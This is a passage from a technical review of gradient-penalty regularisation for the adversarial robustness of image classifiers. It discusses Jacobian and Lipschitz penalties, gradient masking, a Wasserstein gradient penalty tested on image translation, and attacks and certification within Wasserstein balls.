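where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For an image with three pixel values, slopes of 3, −2 and 0.5, and a bound of 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). It raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.55, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of 5.5. In an L2 ball of the same radius, the best perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by 0.1 × √13.25, or about 0.36. Protection against L-infinity perturbations therefore calls for a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient, while protection against L2 perturbations calls for the L2 norm.

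Random noise changes the loss much less than an adversarial perturbation of similar size. If the loss has a slope of 0.01 with respect to each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can raise the loss by 0.96, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 typically changes it by only 0.017 in either direction.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, turned the first-order estimate into a condition for safety. They use a loss ℓ that stays below a threshold ℓ₀ whenever the answer is right. No perturbation of size *ε* or less can cause an error if

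(ℓ₀ − ℓ(*x*) − *ω*(*ε*)) / ‖∇ℓ(*x*)‖ ≥ *ε*

Here *ω*(*ε*) is the most by which the true loss can exceed its first-order estimate, and the gradient norm is L1 for L-infinity perturbations. If the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(*x*) is 2, the gradient norm is 50 and the loss is linear, the image is safe from perturbations up to 0.04, which is more than 8/255 (about 0.031). If nonlinearity can add 0.5 to the loss, the left side falls to 0.03 and the guarantee at 8/255 narrowly fails.

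A small gradient alone does not protect a network. Dividing all the class scores by ten makes their gradients ten times smaller, but it also shrinks the gaps between the correct class's score and the others by the same factor, so the network is no more robust.

### What the penalty costs

Ordinary training runs the network forward to compute the loss, then backward to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. A gradient penalty depends on the gradient with respect to the input pixels, so training with it requires computing how this input gradient changes with the parameters. Double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991, computes the input gradient with a forward and a backward pass, then differentiates that whole calculation with respect to the parameters.

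*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) counts two passes through the network for ordinary training, five for a gradient penalty, and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On the hardware used in the paper, one batch of images took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 seconds with the penalty, and 2.94 seconds with adversarial training. The penalty took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training, but only 63% as long as adversarial training.

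Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by estimating the slope from two values of the loss. If *d* is the gradient direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is a small step, then

‖∇ₓ*L*‖₂² ≈ ((*L*(*x* + *hd*) − *L*(*x*)) / *h*)²

The estimate needs only two ordinary backward passes. On ImageNet, training took about 33 hours instead of 20. The estimate also includes some of the loss's curvature between the two points, so the penalty discourages curvature as well as slope. For L-infinity protection, *d* follows the signs of the gradient. The penalty then depends on the loss after a small FGSM step, which makes the method similar to single-step adversarial training.

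### Loss gradient, Jacobian and Lipschitz constant

The loss gradient combines the slopes of all the class scores into one list. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the scores, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on the probabilities computed from them, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, then with cross-entropy

∇ₓ*L* = Σ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ) · ∇ₓ*z*ₖ

When the network is almost certain of the right class, every factor *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ is close to zero, so the loss gradient is small even if the scores change steeply with the input.

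A Jacobian penalty acts directly on the scores. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every score with respect to every pixel value, which has 30,720 entries for a small colour image and ten classes. The usual penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the penalty by mixing the scores with random weights and computing the gradient of the mixture. One random mixture per image gave nearly the same results as the exact calculation on MNIST, and training took 1.3 times as long as normal. The largest increase in training time they observed was a factor of about 2, on CIFAR-10.

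Both penalties measure slopes only at the training images. A global Lipschitz constant *K* limits the function everywhere, by requiring that for any two images

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)‖ ≤ *K* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖

This bound can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack, but computing the smallest valid *K* exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. A bound for the whole input space can also be too loose to help. The one Finlay and Oberman estimated for their L-infinity tests could not rule out a 100% error rate at any distance. A small *K* also doesn't show that a network is good, since a network that gives every image the same scores has a *K* of zero.

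### Early results and a much stronger one

In early experiments, gradient penalties protected less well than adversarial training against large perturbations. Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with four methods and kept the most damaging result for each image. At 8/255, their best penalised network classified 41.3% of the images correctly, against 54.0% for an adversarially trained one. They describe the difference as about 5%, but in their results it was 12.7 points at 8/255 and 1.7 points at 2/255. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 91.0% against 83.7%, and trained in less than half the time. On ImageNet, a penalty on the L2 norm gave almost no protection at 8/255. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for only 4% of images.

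Hoffman and colleagues report that their Jacobian penalty beat adversarial training on MNIST, but the adversarial training was weak. It used single FGSM steps of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack in the test could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about twelve times as much.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a much better result in 2024 with a simple penalty. They trained a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that processes an image in small windows, starting from a network with ordinary training. The new training loss was

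0.8 · *L* + 1.2 · *ε* · ‖∇ₓ*L*‖₁

with *ε* = 4/255 (they also rescale *ε* to match the network's input units). Apart from the weights 0.8 and 1.2, this is the first-order estimate of the loss under the worst L-infinity perturbation. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
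| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalised network never trained on a perturbed image, yet it reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. The smaller gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may overstate the penalty's effectiveness, because the adversarial training used 4/255 and might have done better at the smaller bounds if it had used those instead. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small network's robust accuracy was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was about 8 points higher with the penalty.

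### Why smooth activations matter

An activation function is the nonlinear step that a network applies to each intermediate value. ReLU, long the standard choice, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape but bend gradually, so their slopes change continuously. Modern vision transformers use smooth functions like these.

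The jump in ReLU's slope at zero interferes with double backpropagation. When a parameter change moves the value entering a ReLU unit from just below zero to just above it, the unit starts contributing to the input gradient. The slope's derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so double backpropagation does not capture this switch. The training step therefore leaves out one of the main ways the input gradient can change. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make the same point more formally, noting that the penalised quantity is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it.

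To test this, they took a ResNet-50 that already had ordinary training, replaced its ReLUs with smooth functions, and retrained it briefly to recover its accuracy. They then applied either a gradient penalty or adversarial training. The ReLU version went through the same steps. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, under attack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under attack |
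|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only about one point with adversarial training. The main problem was that the penalised ReLU network failed to train, since its clean accuracy also collapsed.

Given this experiment, activation functions are a convincing explanation for much of the earlier gap, though probably not all of it. Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU and still became considerably more robust on CIFAR-10, so gradient penalties can work with ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training collapsed, even in smooth networks, when the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. Earlier researchers may have had the same problem.

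### How a flat gradient can hide a weakness

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial perturbations still exist but the network's gradients no longer lead an attack to them. Suppose the loss stays at zero until a pixel value has moved by 0.01, and then rises with a slope of 100. The gradient at the original image is zero, so the penalty there is zero and a single FGSM step has no direction to follow. But changing the pixel value by 0.03 raises the loss to 2. The loss of a ReLU network can have sharp corners like this, where the slope changes suddenly. Smooth activations remove the corners, but the slope can still rise quickly over a short distance.

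Training against a weak attack can produce this kind of false robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer against FGSM, a single-step attack, and at one point the model classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps.

Their penalised network passed several checks for gradient masking. One was AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%. They also computed perturbations on the adversarially trained network and applied them to the penalised one. If masking were protecting the penalised network, these transferred perturbations might have worked better than ones computed on it directly. They worked less well, leaving accuracy at 63.59%, compared with about 54% for the direct ones.

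The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from curvature. At clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average L2 gradient norm, 0.31. Along the path of an attack, however, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network. This is the error *ω*(*ε*) in Finlay and Oberman's condition, which a penalty at the clean image does not control directly. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also applied the penalty at perturbed images, starting from the adversarially trained network, robust accuracy reached 56.49%. That slightly exceeds adversarial training alone, but it requires the attack computations that the penalty was meant to avoid.

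The direction of the gradient also matters. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the network to concentrate the gradient of a likely class's score on the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's size. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.02%. *DeepDefense* (2025) also trains for direction, pushing the loss gradient to point along the image, treated as a vector of pixel values. If the two align exactly, any perturbation at right angles to the image vector leaves the loss unchanged to first order, though larger perturbations can still raise it through curvature.

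### Jacobian and Lipschitz penalties since 2025

Recent Jacobian penalties have produced modest gains, mostly against weak attacks. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of measuring the size of the Jacobian. Its proposed penalty finds the pixel value to which the class scores are jointly most sensitive and penalises the slopes of the scores with respect to that value. Under PGD, this raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 20.2% to 23.4% on a reduced version of ImageNet. The Frobenius penalty reached 13.3% and 20.7%. The PGD attack took only two steps, so a stronger attack would probably lower all of these figures.

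Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, penalise a network when it stretches distances too much. Their classifier turns an image into a short list of features, then picks the class whose stored example has the nearest features. If every change smaller than *r* in the features leaves the class unchanged, and the network stretches distances around the image by at most a factor *K*, then every change smaller than *r*/*K* in the image also leaves the class unchanged. Lowering *K* helps only if *r* doesn't shrink in the same proportion, just as dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't make a classifier more robust.

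With the gradient penalty, training adds Gaussian noise to each image and penalises the network if its features move by more than *K* times the distance between the original and noisy images. On MNIST, the classifier trained this way kept about 53% accuracy under a PGD attack with an L-infinity bound of 0.20, while all the networks without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance needed to change the classifier's answer was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

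These results come with no guarantee, because the CIFAR-10 network exceeded the limit of 0.032 for 95% of the sampled pairs. Even a network that met the limit in every sample could have a much greater stretch in a direction rarely sampled, because sampling with random noise measures roughly the average stretch over all directions. With 3,072 pixel values, the greatest stretch can be up to √3072 (about 55) times that average.

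Khan and colleagues also describe a mistake that made their classifier look more robust than it was. In early tests, the attack maximized a loss that included the Lipschitz penalty, which the classifier does not use to choose a class. The penalty steered the attack away from perturbations that would have changed the predicted class.

Some work on these penalties has other aims. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises slopes layer by layer in small networks and reports an average accuracy of 76.70%, compared with 76.36% for an input-gradient penalty and 76.27% without regularisation. Martnishn ran no attacks and warns against applying the results to adversarial perturbations.

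The highest published robust accuracies, such as the 75.28% on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's survey, still come from adversarial training. The newest of the 98 models in that part of the survey dates from 2024. These models are often much larger than the one Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and some train on extra images, so the gap to their 39.60% comes from much more than the choice of penalty. On ImageNet at 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report 59.56% for an adversarially trained large Swin transformer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks another large Swin transformer, by Xu and colleagues, first on RobustBench, so the record is probably at or slightly above 60%.

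### Tests beyond small perturbations

The main experiments in this line of work measure accuracy on clean, noisy or adversarially perturbed images, but not on shifts, rotations or new viewpoints. Hoffman and colleagues came closest to testing large in-class variation when they tested networks trained on MNIST on USPS, a separate collection of handwritten digits. The USPS digits differ from MNIST in handwriting and resolution, so the test mixes in-class variation with distribution shift.

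In this small test, the Jacobian penalty reduced the average norm of the Jacobian on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1, making the network's scores flatter around its training images. But accuracy on the new handwriting in USPS rose only from 80.4% to 81.3%, which is within the margin of error. A standard penalty on the size of the network's weights reduced the Jacobian norm less, to 4.6, yet raised accuracy on USPS to 83.3%.

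## The Wasserstein gradient penalty and its translation test

An L2 gradient penalty flattens the loss equally in every direction around an image, including the directions that lead to another class. Lin and colleagues argue that a penalty strong enough to stop adversarial attacks therefore oversmooths the classifier and lowers test accuracy. They propose measuring slopes with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness must be moved, and how far, to turn one image into another. If most images a short Wasserstein distance away still show the same object, training can strongly flatten the network in the directions of those images while allowing its output to change in others.

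### Noise that moves brightness

Bishop's derivation of the gradient penalty started from noise that changes every pixel independently. Lin and colleagues start from noise with covariance *η*²*G*(*x*)⁻¹, where *η* sets the strength. The matrix *G*(*x*), called a metric tensor, turns a small change *ξ* in the image *x* into a squared distance:

dist(*x*, *x* + *ξ*)² ≈ *ξ*ᵀ *G*(*x*) *ξ*

If *G*(*x*) is the identity matrix, this is the squared Euclidean length, and the noise is the same as Bishop's. For the Wasserstein distance, *G*(*x*) differs from image to image, because the distance a change produces depends on where the brightness already is. The covariance contains the inverse of *G*(*x*), so the noise is stronger in directions where the distance grows more slowly.

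Theorem 1 of the paper gives the average loss under this noise. For a network with a single output *f*(*x*) and a loss ℓ that depends on that output,

average noisy loss ≈ average clean loss + (*η*²/2) · average of [ ℓ″ · ∇*f*ᵀ *G*(*x*)⁻¹ ∇*f* + ℓ′ · Δ*f* ]

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. ∇*f*ᵀ *G*(*x*)⁻¹ ∇*f* is the squared length of the gradient in the chosen geometry. Δ is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which measures curvature in that geometry. With the Euclidean distance, the formula reduces to Bishop's expansion. The approximation holds only for small *η*. With a large *η*, the penalty may no longer match training with noise, but it still flattens the network most in the directions where the Wasserstein distance is short.

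The experiments leave out the curvature term. Lin and colleagues justify this by saying that ℓ′ vanishes when the network's predictions are correct, which is true of the squared error but not of cross-entropy as they write it. If *f* is the probability of the right class, then ℓ = −ln *f* and ℓ′ = −1/*f*, which approaches −1 as the network becomes certain. Bishop's averaging argument is a better justification. If *f* equals the true probability *p* of the label, ℓ′ is −1/*p* with probability *p* and 1/(1 − *p*) otherwise, so its average is zero. The curvature term is also hard to compute, and Lin and colleagues leave it for later work.

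Cross-entropy simplifies the remaining term. Since ℓ″ = 1/*f*² = (ℓ′)², multiplying the squared slope of the output by ℓ″ gives the squared slope of the loss. The training objective in the experiments is therefore

ℓ + *η*² · ∇ₓℓᵀ *G*(*x*)⁻¹ ∇ₓℓ

with the factor of ½ absorbed into *η*.

### From a pixel graph to a penalty

Computing a Wasserstein distance requires finding an optimal transport plan, which would be far too slow to do at every training step. The penalty avoids this because it uses only *G*(*x*)⁻¹, which has a simple form.

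The construction begins with a graph that has one node per pixel. An edge with weight *ω*ᵢⱼ joins each pixel *i* to each nearby pixel *j*. Lin and colleagues gave all edges the same weight and tried joining pixels within a radius of 2, 4, 6 or 8. The next step multiplies each edge's weight by the average brightness of its two pixels, (*xᵢ* + *xⱼ*)/2.

These products fill a matrix *L*(*x*), the image-weighted Laplacian, which has one row and one column per pixel. The entry for two joined pixels is minus the product for their edge. The diagonal entry for a pixel is the sum of the products for all its edges, and every other entry is zero. This matrix is the inverse of *G*(*x*), or strictly a pseudo-inverse, because *L*(*x*) turns any list of equal numbers into zeros. Putting it into the penalty and multiplying out gives

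∇ℓᵀ *L*(*x*) ∇ℓ = Σ *ω*ᵢⱼ · (∂ℓ/∂*xᵢ* − ∂ℓ/∂*xⱼ*)² · (*xᵢ* + *xⱼ*)/2

where the sum runs over all edges. The square root of this quantity is the Wasserstein gradient norm. The paper's version also divides each brightness by a factor *dᵢ*, the pixel's share of the total edge weight. Away from the image border *dᵢ* is the same for every pixel, so it mostly just rescales the penalty.

The noise has covariance *η*²*L*(*x*), which uses the same matrix. For each edge, a random amount of brightness with mean zero and variance *η*² times the edge's product is taken from one pixel and added to the other. The noise therefore moves brightness between nearby pixels without changing the total, and moves more of it where the image is bright.

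The sum is quick to compute because the graph looks the same around every pixel, apart from those near the border. Lin and colleagues go through the possible offsets between joined pixels, such as one row down and two columns across. For each offset, they run two small filters:

1. A filter with the values 1 and −1 slides over the input gradient and gives the difference in slope for every pair of pixels with that offset.
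2. A filter with the values ½ and ½ slides over the image, after division by *dᵢ*, and gives the average brightness of every pair.

They square the first result, multiply it by the second, and add up the products over all pixels and colour channels. The penalty is the total over all offsets. Graphics processors are very fast at such convolutions, and Lin and colleagues call the extra computation over a Euclidean penalty negligible, though they give no timings. Both penalties require double backpropagation.

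### Four pixels in a row

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, each with brightness *m*, and every *ω*ᵢⱼ and *dᵢ* equals 1. Joining only direct neighbours gives three edges, each with average brightness *m*. If the loss has slopes (1, −1, 1, −1) with respect to the four pixels, the slopes differ by 2 across every edge, so the penalty is 3 × 2² × *m* = 12*m*. If the slopes are (1, 1, 1, 1), they don't differ across any edge, so the penalty is zero. The Euclidean penalty is the sum of the squared slopes, which is 4 in both cases.

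| Slopes of the loss | Euclidean penalty | Wasserstein, direct neighbours | Wasserstein, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 4*m* | 12*m* |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 | 12*m* | 12*m* |

(With the paper's own *dᵢ*, the 12*m* for direct neighbours becomes 48*m*, and the zero stays zero.)

With direct neighbours only, the penalty is three times as high for the fine pattern of slopes as for the coarse one, which is useful against adversarial perturbations that alternate from pixel to pixel. With a radius of 2 and equal weights, the two patterns receive the same penalty. If every pixel were joined to every other, the penalty for an evenly bright image would depend only on how far the slopes are from their average, not on their arrangement. A large radius therefore makes the penalty more like the Euclidean one, except that it still weights by brightness and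 does not penalize the uniform part of the slopes. Lin and colleagues chose the radius by grid search but do not report its value.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) had already suggested penalising differences between neighbouring slopes, but for another purpose. The paper deals with maps of the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and the penalty was meant to make these maps more coherent. It was not weighted by brightness.

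The Wasserstein penalty is zero when all slopes are equal, because moving brightness from one pixel to another then leaves the loss unchanged. But an attacker with an L-infinity bound can also brighten the whole image. In the earlier example, where every pixel value has a slope of 0.01, brightening by 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96, even though the penalty is zero.

The penalty also ignores slopes between black pixels. If the last two of the four pixels are black, the alternating slopes contribute 4*m* to the penalty at the first edge, 2*m* at the second and nothing at the third, for a total of 6*m*. In an image of a white digit on a black page, most edges join two black pixels, so the slopes in the background can vary freely, but an attacker can still add faint grey noise there. For a black digit on a white page, the penalty acts mainly on the background.

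### Why the penalty should help with translation

The connection with translation follows from a short argument. Let *g*(*a*) be the slope of the loss with respect to the brightness at position *a*. Sliding the picture to the right by a small distance *t* carries the brightness *x*(*a*) from *a* to *a* + *t*, where the slope is *g*(*a* + *t*). The loss therefore changes by about *t* · *x*(*a*) · *g′*(*a*), where *g′* is the rate at which *g* changes from left to right. Adding this up over the image gives

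change in loss per pixel of shift = Σ *x*(*a*) · *g′*(*a*)

If an image's total brightness is 1, the right-hand side is the brightness-weighted average of *g′*. In the same continuous setting, the squared Wasserstein gradient norm is at least the weighted average of *g′*², since it also includes differences from top to bottom. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the loss for such an image changes by at most the Wasserstein gradient norm per pixel of shift, in any direction.

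The bound can be loose. Suppose *g′* is 3 over half of the brightness and −1 over the other half, with no differences from top to bottom. The loss then rises by 1 per pixel of shift, but the norm is √5, or about 2.2. Reducing the norm also makes the loss less sensitive to many movements of brightness other than shifts.

The L2 gradient norm also gives a bound, but only when multiplied by the L2 length of the shift, which depends on the picture. That length was about 9.8 for moving the edge between black and white by one pixel, and it is much smaller for a blurred or low-contrast picture. A Euclidean penalty should therefore help somewhat with translation, but with a much weaker guarantee for sharp images.

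A large shift needs the bound along its whole path. If *x*ₛ is the image after a shift of *s* pixels, then

|ℓ(*x*ₛ) − ℓ(*x*₀)| ≤ *s* × (largest Wasserstein gradient norm between *x*₀ and *x*ₛ)

Cross-entropy below ln 2, or about 0.69, means the right class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. If the loss starts at 0.1 and the norm stays below 0.05 along the path, no shift of up to 11 pixels can cause an error.

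Training reduces the gradient norm only at the original images. The training objective doesn't keep the norm small after a shift of five pixels unless the training set happens to include similar pictures in that position. Finlay and Oberman's condition had the same weakness, but here the path from the original image to the changed one is much longer. Training on shifted copies, with the penalty applied to each, would cover more of that path, but Lin and colleagues didn't train on shifted copies.

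The argument also assumes that nothing moves out of the frame. When part of a bright sky moves out and dark padding replaces it, the total brightness falls, and the penalty does not limit how strongly the loss depends on that total.

### The two experiments

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. They replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth activation function, which later work suggests is important for gradient penalties. One network had no penalty, one the Euclidean penalty and one the Wasserstein penalty. They used no random crops or other augmentation, which helps explain why the network without a penalty classified only 83.71% of clean test images correctly. Every network reached a training error near zero.

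The first experiment measured errors on clean images, under FGSM, and under I-FGSM with 20 steps of 2/255 within a bound of 8/255. The second experiment counted the label flips in sequences of shifted images. Each sequence was made from one of 1,000 randomly drawn test images, with padding to fill the gap left by each shift, and its flips were counted separately.

| Test | No penalty | Euclidean | Wasserstein |
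|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 16.29% | 15.61% | 15.35% |
| Error under FGSM, 8/255 | 82.22% | 31.10% | 30.20% |
| Error under FGSM, 25/255 | 89.72% | 66.83% | 44.32% |
| Error under I-FGSM, 8/255 | 90.15% | 40.06% | 32.12% |
| Mean flips, horizontal shifts | 10.009 | 7.898 | 6.488 |
| Mean flips, vertical shifts | 9.920 | 9.437 | 7.956 |

The Euclidean penalty cut the error under FGSM at 8/255 by 62%, but it reduced prediction flips under vertical translation by only 5% and under horizontal translation by 21%. In the same training setup, it therefore gave a large gain against small perturbations but a small gain in stability to translation. This is the clearest result in the paper, and it does not depend on how well the Wasserstein penalty works.

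The Wasserstein penalty reduced flips by 35% for horizontal shifts and 20% for vertical ones. Compared with the Euclidean penalty, it gave 18% fewer horizontal flips and 16% fewer vertical ones. The two penalties were less than a point apart against FGSM at 8/255, so the Wasserstein penalty's advantage was larger for translation than for this attack, as one would expect from the argument about moving brightness. But its advantage was larger still against FGSM at 25/255, where its error was 22.5 points lower, and it was 8 points against I-FGSM. Neither attack is limited to moving brightness, so the theory of translation does not explain these gains. The penalty may have produced them by suppressing finely alternating slopes more strongly.

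The network was more stable with the Wasserstein penalty but still far from stable, since its predicted class changed between six and eight times per sequence.

### Weak points in the evidence

The robustness figures are probably much too high. The network with the Wasserstein penalty classified 67.88% of images correctly under I-FGSM at 8/255. The penalised networks of Finlay and Oberman and of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached only about 40% at this bound against several attacks, and the most robust adversarially trained model in Bunzel's survey reached 75.28%. It would be surprising if ResNet-20 came so close to that figure with a simple penalty, no augmentation and no loss of clean accuracy.

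The results for the undefended network also suggest that the attack was weak. The network still classified 9.85% of images correctly under I-FGSM, although a strong attack at this bound normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. One likely cause, described by Croce and Hein, is that cross-entropy is too flat to guide an attack when the network is very confident. A gradient penalty can encourage such confidence. Lin and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not use random restarts, a loss insensitive to confidence, or a gradient-free attack. They compare their results with a published FGSM error of 37.52%, but agreement on a weak attack does not show that a network would withstand a stronger one.

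Chance could account for some of the small differences. The clean errors of the two penalised networks differ by 0.26 points, or 26 of the 10,000 test images. The paper doesn't report how much any of its figures vary across repeated training runs, and networks trained from different random starting values can differ in robustness. The Euclidean penalty treats horizontal and vertical directions alike, yet it reduced horizontal flips by 21% and vertical flips by 5%. This may be because objects in the photographs extend or vary differently in the two directions. But if the gap arose by chance in one training run, the Wasserstein penalty's advantage could have too.

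The Wasserstein penalty had a slight advantage in the search for the best settings because it has a radius to tune as well as a strength. Lin and colleagues do not report whether they chose these settings on the test images or on a separate set.

The paper does not report accuracy on the shifted images, and a low flip count is hard to interpret without it. Its text also does not state the range of the shifts, so the counts cannot be converted into a flip probability. Ten flips would mean a new prediction at every second step if there were 20 steps, but at about every sixth step if there were 62, which is enough to slide a 32-pixel image out of the frame on either side. Over that wider range, many of the images would show only a strip of the object or none of it, and it would not be a fault for the network's predictions to change there.

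The natural comparison for the penalty is training on shifted images, which greatly raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy in tests by Engstrom and colleagues. Lin and colleagues tested no network trained this way, so their results do not show whether the penalty is a useful alternative to augmentation or adds anything to it. Translation is also the in-class variation that best suits the Wasserstein distance. The experiments do not cover rotation, lighting, pose or background, although Lin and colleagues refer to all types of natural variation in their conclusion.

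Lin and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and leave a fuller evaluation to later work. No one seems to have replicated the translation test since. Later research on Wasserstein distance and robustness has instead mostly studied attacks and defenses within a Wasserstein ball, the set of images within a given Wasserstein distance of the original.

### Attacks inside a Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein ball plays the same role here as the L-infinity ball in ordinary adversarial training. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) introduced the first attack constrained to a Wasserstein ball. Lin and colleagues learned of it while writing their own paper. The attack is a form of PGD, so after each step to increase the loss, it must project the image back onto the ball. Projecting onto an L-infinity ball only requires clipping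 each pixel value, but projecting onto a Wasserstein ball requires solving an optimisation problem over transport plans.

Wong and colleagues made the problem manageable by adding an entropy term, which spreads out the transport plan and allows a fast approximate solution, and by letting brightness move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of each pixel. Their radius is a Wasserstein-1 distance, so 0.1 corresponds to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel. At this radius, the attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training with the same kind of attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% accuracy on clean images.

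A network trained for provable robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 also did well, with its accuracy falling only from 66% to 61%. The attack used in this test later turned out to be weak, so the result is limited evidence that robustness to pixel changes carries over to movements of brightness.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, found that the approximate solution often stops well inside the ball. In one check, they took two random lists of numbers 0.797 apart and moved one into a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The result should have been exactly 0.5 from the centre, but the approximate method put it between 0.267 and 0.437 away, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With an exact method, an attack of radius 0.005 reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% for the best version of the earlier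 attack. This radius allows only half a percent of the brightness to move by one pixel.

Training against a stronger attack gave a more robust network. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, Wu and colleagues' network reached 56.8% accuracy under three attacks, compared with 41.2% for a network trained with the earlier attack. On MNIST at a radius of 0.5, the accuracies were 59.7% and 0.6%.

The strongest perturbations also looked different from the earlier ones. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, and attributed this to the Wasserstein distance. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect by strengthening the entropy term, and found that when this term is weak, the attack moves the brightness of only a few pixels.

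This is expected with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is proportional to the amount of brightness moved. To first order, the best attack uses its whole allowance on the move that raises the loss most per pixel of distance, until no brightness is left to move there. Lin and colleagues' penalty comes from the Wasserstein-2 distance and adds up squared differences over all edges. One very steep pair of pixels in an otherwise flat image adds little to this sum, but it could be enough for a Wasserstein-1 attack. The two distances are both 1 when a whole picture slides by one pixel, but they differ when only a little brightness moves. Moving half a percent of the brightness by one pixel is a distance of 0.005 in Wasserstein-1 and √0.005, or about 0.07, in Wasserstein-2. Lin and colleagues did not test their networks against either kind of attack.

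Another weakness comes from scaling every image to the same total brightness before measuring the distance. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided all the pixel values in MNIST images by 30. The scaling undoes this change, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and dimmed images is zero. The network that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits. Hu and colleagues therefore require an attack to preserve the total brightness. This excludes dimming from the allowed attacks but does not make a network stable to it. Lin and colleagues' penalty has the same weakness, because it is zero when the slopes are equal.

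### Guarantees inside the ball

Proving robustness within a Wasserstein ball is harder than within a pixel ball. Wong and colleagues explain why the usual method, which tracks bounds on each pixel's value through the network, fails here. Emptying a single pixel into its neighbours, or filling it from them, changes the image by only a small Wasserstein distance, so even a small ball allows each pixel its full range. The bounds then include images outside the ball, with every pixel at an extreme, and the proof cannot succeed.

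*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids the problem by describing an image through flows, the amounts of brightness that pass between directly neighbouring pixels. The smallest total flow that turns one image into another equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between them, if distance between pixels is measured along rows and columns. A guarantee for changes in the flows therefore gives a guarantee for the image. The paper then applies randomised smoothing, adding noise to the flows instead of the pixels.

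Like Lin and colleagues' noise, this noise moves random amounts of brightness between nearby pixels. The amounts have the same spread everywhere in Levine and Feizi's method, but in Lin and colleagues' method they depend on the brightness of the image.

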